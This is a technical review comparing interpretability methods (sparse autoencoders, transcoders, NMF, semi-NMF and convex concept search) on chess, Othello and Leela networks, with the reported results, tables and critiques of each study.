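Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to measure the quality of sparse autoencoders, because a program can check many properties of a position. They studied two small language models that predict the next move from a list of moves, with no board as input. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. For each game, the team trained more than 500 autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the 512 activations after the sixth layer.

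In these models, each activation vector belongs to a point in the list of moves instead of a square on the board. The features therefore have no coefficient maps, and "a knight on f3" and "a knight on g3" are separate properties.

The chess list has 768 such properties, one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares. The team scored the autoencoders in two ways, both based on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector:

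- **Coverage** takes the best single feature for each property and averages their F1 scores.
- **Board reconstruction** selects features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses them together to predict the boards in another 1,000.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
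| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction if the features are narrow. Suppose three features together detect every knight on f3, each in a different third of the positions that have one, with no false alarms. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is only 0.5.

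The untrained model scored far lower, which is reassuring because in tests on language models, features from random networks did almost as well as those from trained networks. But the probes show that the activations contain information about the board that the autoencoders did not capture. Autoencoders with 8,192 features also did better than those with 4,096 on these measures, although both did equally well on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

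Like probes, both scores cover only concepts that someone listed in advance. Karvonen and colleagues also tested strategic properties such as pins, chosen partly from the AlphaZero work. They found a feature for moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, wherever the pieces are. Many other features reflected only surface properties of the text, such as the presence of a particular token.

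### Comparing good and bad continuations in Leela

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) is the sparse autoencoder study closest to the AlphaZero work. It uses convolutional versions of Leela. Its autoencoder reconstructs each square's 256 activations from 2,048 features, about 73 of which are active at a time, and explains 81% of the variation in the activations.

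The aim was to find features related to plans. Each training example pairs a starting position with a later one, taken either from the line of play that the network prefers or from a worse line. The autoencoder has one group of features for what the two lines share and another for what distinguishes them. An extra penalty enforces this division:

Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺d⁻

The c's are the shared features' coefficients, the d's are the distinguishing features' coefficients, and the signs mark the better and worse lines. A feature with coefficients of 2 and 1.5 in the two lines adds 0.5 to the penalty if it is shared and 3 if it is distinguishing. A distinguishing feature that is active in only one line adds nothing.

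The division into distinguishing and shared features did not work well. A probe that used the distinguishing features to tell better lines from worse ones had an F1 score of 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the shared features, which should contain no such information. Guessing would give about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common.

Poupart shows two hand-picked features, one that seems to concern the safety of pieces and another for rook threats. Other features responded mainly to one square, such as a1, or to a single line of play. Poupart uses NMF only to simplify the autoencoder's coefficients before a clustering program groups them.

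### Half a million features in a chess transformer

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies BT4, a version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without search. BT4 has 15 layers, each with an attention module that moves information between squares and an MLP that processes each square separately. The team trained a sparse substitute for each attention module and MLP.

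The substitute for the MLPs is a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding its own input. Its features therefore describe a step of the calculation. The transcoder keeps the 30 largest coefficients at each square and sets the rest to zero. The substitute for attention is low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), whose features also show which squares their information came from.

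Each substitute has 16,384 features, so the whole network has about 490,000, compared with 720 in the AlphaZero analysis. Training used 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million full boards. The substitutes are approximate, and in some layers they leave more than a quarter of the variation in the original output unexplained.

#### Types of feature

The team sorted its examples into seven types and wrote a rule for each of 21 features, much like the programs proposed earlier for testing AlphaZero's labels. Here precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. These are some of the results:

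| Type | Where the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The opponent's knights | 100% | 100% |
| Source or target | The square that the network's top move leaves | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Source or target | The square where the top move arrives | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Value | Every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Capture | An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
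| Tactics | A rook or queen that the player will lose because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Spatial relation | Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| Movement | Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |

These labels are much better supported than those of AlphaZero's NMF features, which people assigned by looking at maps. But the 21 features are a tiny, selected share of the total, so we can't tell from them how many of the rest have a simple meaning.

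Low recall also means that a label is incomplete. Half the squares on every board have the same colour as the player's king, but the spatial feature is active on only 8.6% of them, so the label describes where the feature can appear but not what activates it. The team suggests that its rules are often too coarse because the network's features are more specific. NMF with only 36 features would tend to produce features that are broader than the rules.

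The value feature marks squares all over the board to represent a fact about the whole position. This kind of mismatch between the marked squares and what the feature represents may also make some of AlphaZero's features unreadable.

#### Ratings by three players

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responded to the same thing and how complex that thing was. The comparison included neurons, the individual units in the MLPs.

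| What the players rated | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

To keep the comparison blind, the team hid the source squares of the Lorsa features, which probably made those features harder to interpret. The higher complexity scores suggest that triviality alone does not explain why the features were more consistent.

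The ratings support interpreting combinations of units rather than single units. NMF also combines units, but the comparison did not include NMF features, so the ratings don't show how NMF would compare. The comparison also left out random directions, which annotators in earlier work on BERT had found as meaningful as real units.

Neurons can also be more readable in other networks. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board. Compact trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Fitting a tree is a different test from having a person rate a neuron, but this result suggests that analysts should check individual neurons before assuming that a network needs a decomposition.

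#### Following features to a move

The team also used the features to trace how BT4 chooses a move. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

One attention feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. It was correctly active on g7 but not on h7, which the rook didn't defend. When the team copied its activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature to track which squares the rook defends.

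Three other attention features seemed to carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this connection in all three lowered the probability only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice their contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but that goes beyond removing the features and may push the activations to values the network doesn't normally produce.

The team also found that White's own pawn on g2 was lowering the network's probability of checkmate. Taking the pawn off the board raised the probability to 91.7%, and removing the "own pawn" feature from g2 raised it to 90.6%. The close match is to be expected, because this feature is in the first layer and is almost a copy of the input. The team still used it to trace the pawn's influence through later features, including one related to queen exchanges.

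McGrath and colleagues called for a way to relate late features to earlier ones, and this method provides one. It finds the features that most affect each move's probability and measures how removing one changes the important features in later layers. The sets of important features for BT4's top two moves overlapped by 7% on average, so the network seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel.

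### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues returned to AlphaZero itself and used its search to look for concepts. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

minimise Σ|v| subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. The vector therefore represents something that the preferred line has more of. The team reversed the inequality to look for things that the preferred line avoids. The problem is convex, so it has none of NMF's poor local minima. As written, however, v = 0 is a solution, so a practical version also needs a margin or some other way to rule it out.

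The entries of v can be positive or negative. They cover the activations of the whole board, as the weights of McGrath and colleagues' probes do, so v can describe a plan involving distant pieces, but it is tied to fixed squares.

This procedure finds many vectors that are useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. The student trains on some of these positions and takes a test on the others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
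2. **Novelty.** The team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations of AlphaZero's games, and then from those of human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters. The novelty filter measures what is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, which isn't quite the same as what human players don't know.

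The team then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
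| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for whole-number changes with that average and that mix of rises and falls. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper implies.

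It is also unclear what caused the gain. The experiment had no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming. Each concept had only about four puzzles before and four after, so differences in difficulty could also have affected the results.

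Even so, this validates a concept differently from giving it a label. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The team found it hard to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. A concept like this might look meaningless on a coefficient map, and some of AlphaZero's unexplained NMF features might be easier for people to learn from examples than from a name.

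### Semi-NMF and the case for factorisation

Semi-NMF minimises the same error as NMF but requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. Removing the penalty, encoder and constant vector from a sparse autoencoder leaves the semi-NMF problem.

Negative entries in the features allow some of the cancellation that NMF avoids. For example, adding the features (1, 1) and (1, −1) rebuilds (2, 0), because they cancel in the second channel.

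Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the revised version of *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*, limit this problem by keeping only the largest entries of each feature vector. They factorised MLP activations from three language models into 100 to 400 features and compared the results with sparse autoencoders in two tests:

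- **Detection.** A language model described each feature, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF features matched the fitting sentences better. Overall they did about as well as large public autoencoders, and better than autoencoders with the same number of features and the same training data.
- **Steering.** The team amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and another model judged whether the text expressed the feature's concept and remained fluent. Semi-NMF beat the autoencoders in all the layers tested. It often matched or beat a method that used labelled examples.

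Factorisation can compete with sparse autoencoders, at least with a few hundred features. In the fairest version of the detection test, where both methods had the same data and number of features, semi-NMF did better. It is unknown whether it would still do better with thousands of features.

The team also factorised the feature vectors themselves, using fewer features each time. Features for individual weekdays merged into broader ones, such as features for the middle and end of the week. On a game network, this could show which narrow features belong together without factorising the activations again for every value of K.

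Results from image networks are less favourable to semi-NMF. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) checked how many labelled categories, such as "person", had a feature that detected them reasonably well. A sparse autoencoder had such features for 26.4% of the categories, and semi-NMF for 7.9%. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, while semi-NMF seems to have had only 256. But the number of features can't fully explain the gap, because k-means with 16,384 clusters reached only 2.6%.

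Large factorisations are also difficult to run. *DUNE* (2026), a study of language models, had to fit semi-NMF on a sample of 400,000 tokens because the program kept every token's coefficients in GPU memory. BT4's 800 million training squares and 16,384 features would require about 13 trillion coefficients. An autoencoder can discard its coefficients after each batch. Semi-NMF can also work in batches, as Beattie and colleagues showed, so memory use is more an engineering problem than a fundamental limit.

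### The missing comparison on a game network

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect their results:

| Method and network | Negative entries in feature vectors | Number of features | Sparsity | Search or output information | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, AlphaZero | No | 36 per block | No explicit penalty | None | Inspection of maps |
| NMF, CoinRun | No | 4 to 16 | No explicit penalty | Value output, when factorising attributions | Removing features from the network |
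| Sparse autoencoders, chess and Othello models | Yes | 4,096 or 8,192 | Penalty on coefficients | None | Known board properties and an untrained control |
| Contrastive autoencoder, Leela | Yes | 2,048 | Penalty; about 73 active | Better and worse lines chosen using network outputs | Probe for better lines, with weak results |
| Transcoders and Lorsa, BT4 | Yes | 16,384 per module | 30 active per square | Outputs of each module | Rules, blind ratings and interventions |
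| Convex optimisation, AlphaZero | Yes | One per problem | Penalty on vector entries | Preferred and rejected lines from search | Teaching another network and grandmasters |
| Semi-NMF, language models | Yes | 100 to 400 | Small entries of feature vectors set to zero | None | Detection and steering |

No published study seems to compare NMF with any of the newer methods on the same game network. The BT4 features are better supported by evidence than AlphaZero's NMF features, but this could be due to the method, the number of features, the network or the effort that went into testing.

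The convolutional versions of Leela would be good for distinguishing between these explanations. If their blocks end in a ReLU, an analyst could run NMF, semi-NMF and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, first with 36 features each and then with 2,048. With 2,048 features, ordinary NMF would need an added sparsity penalty, since it could otherwise copy the channels and leave the rest of the features unused.

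The comparison should then apply the same rules, blind ratings and interventions to every method, with a random control of the same size for each set of features.
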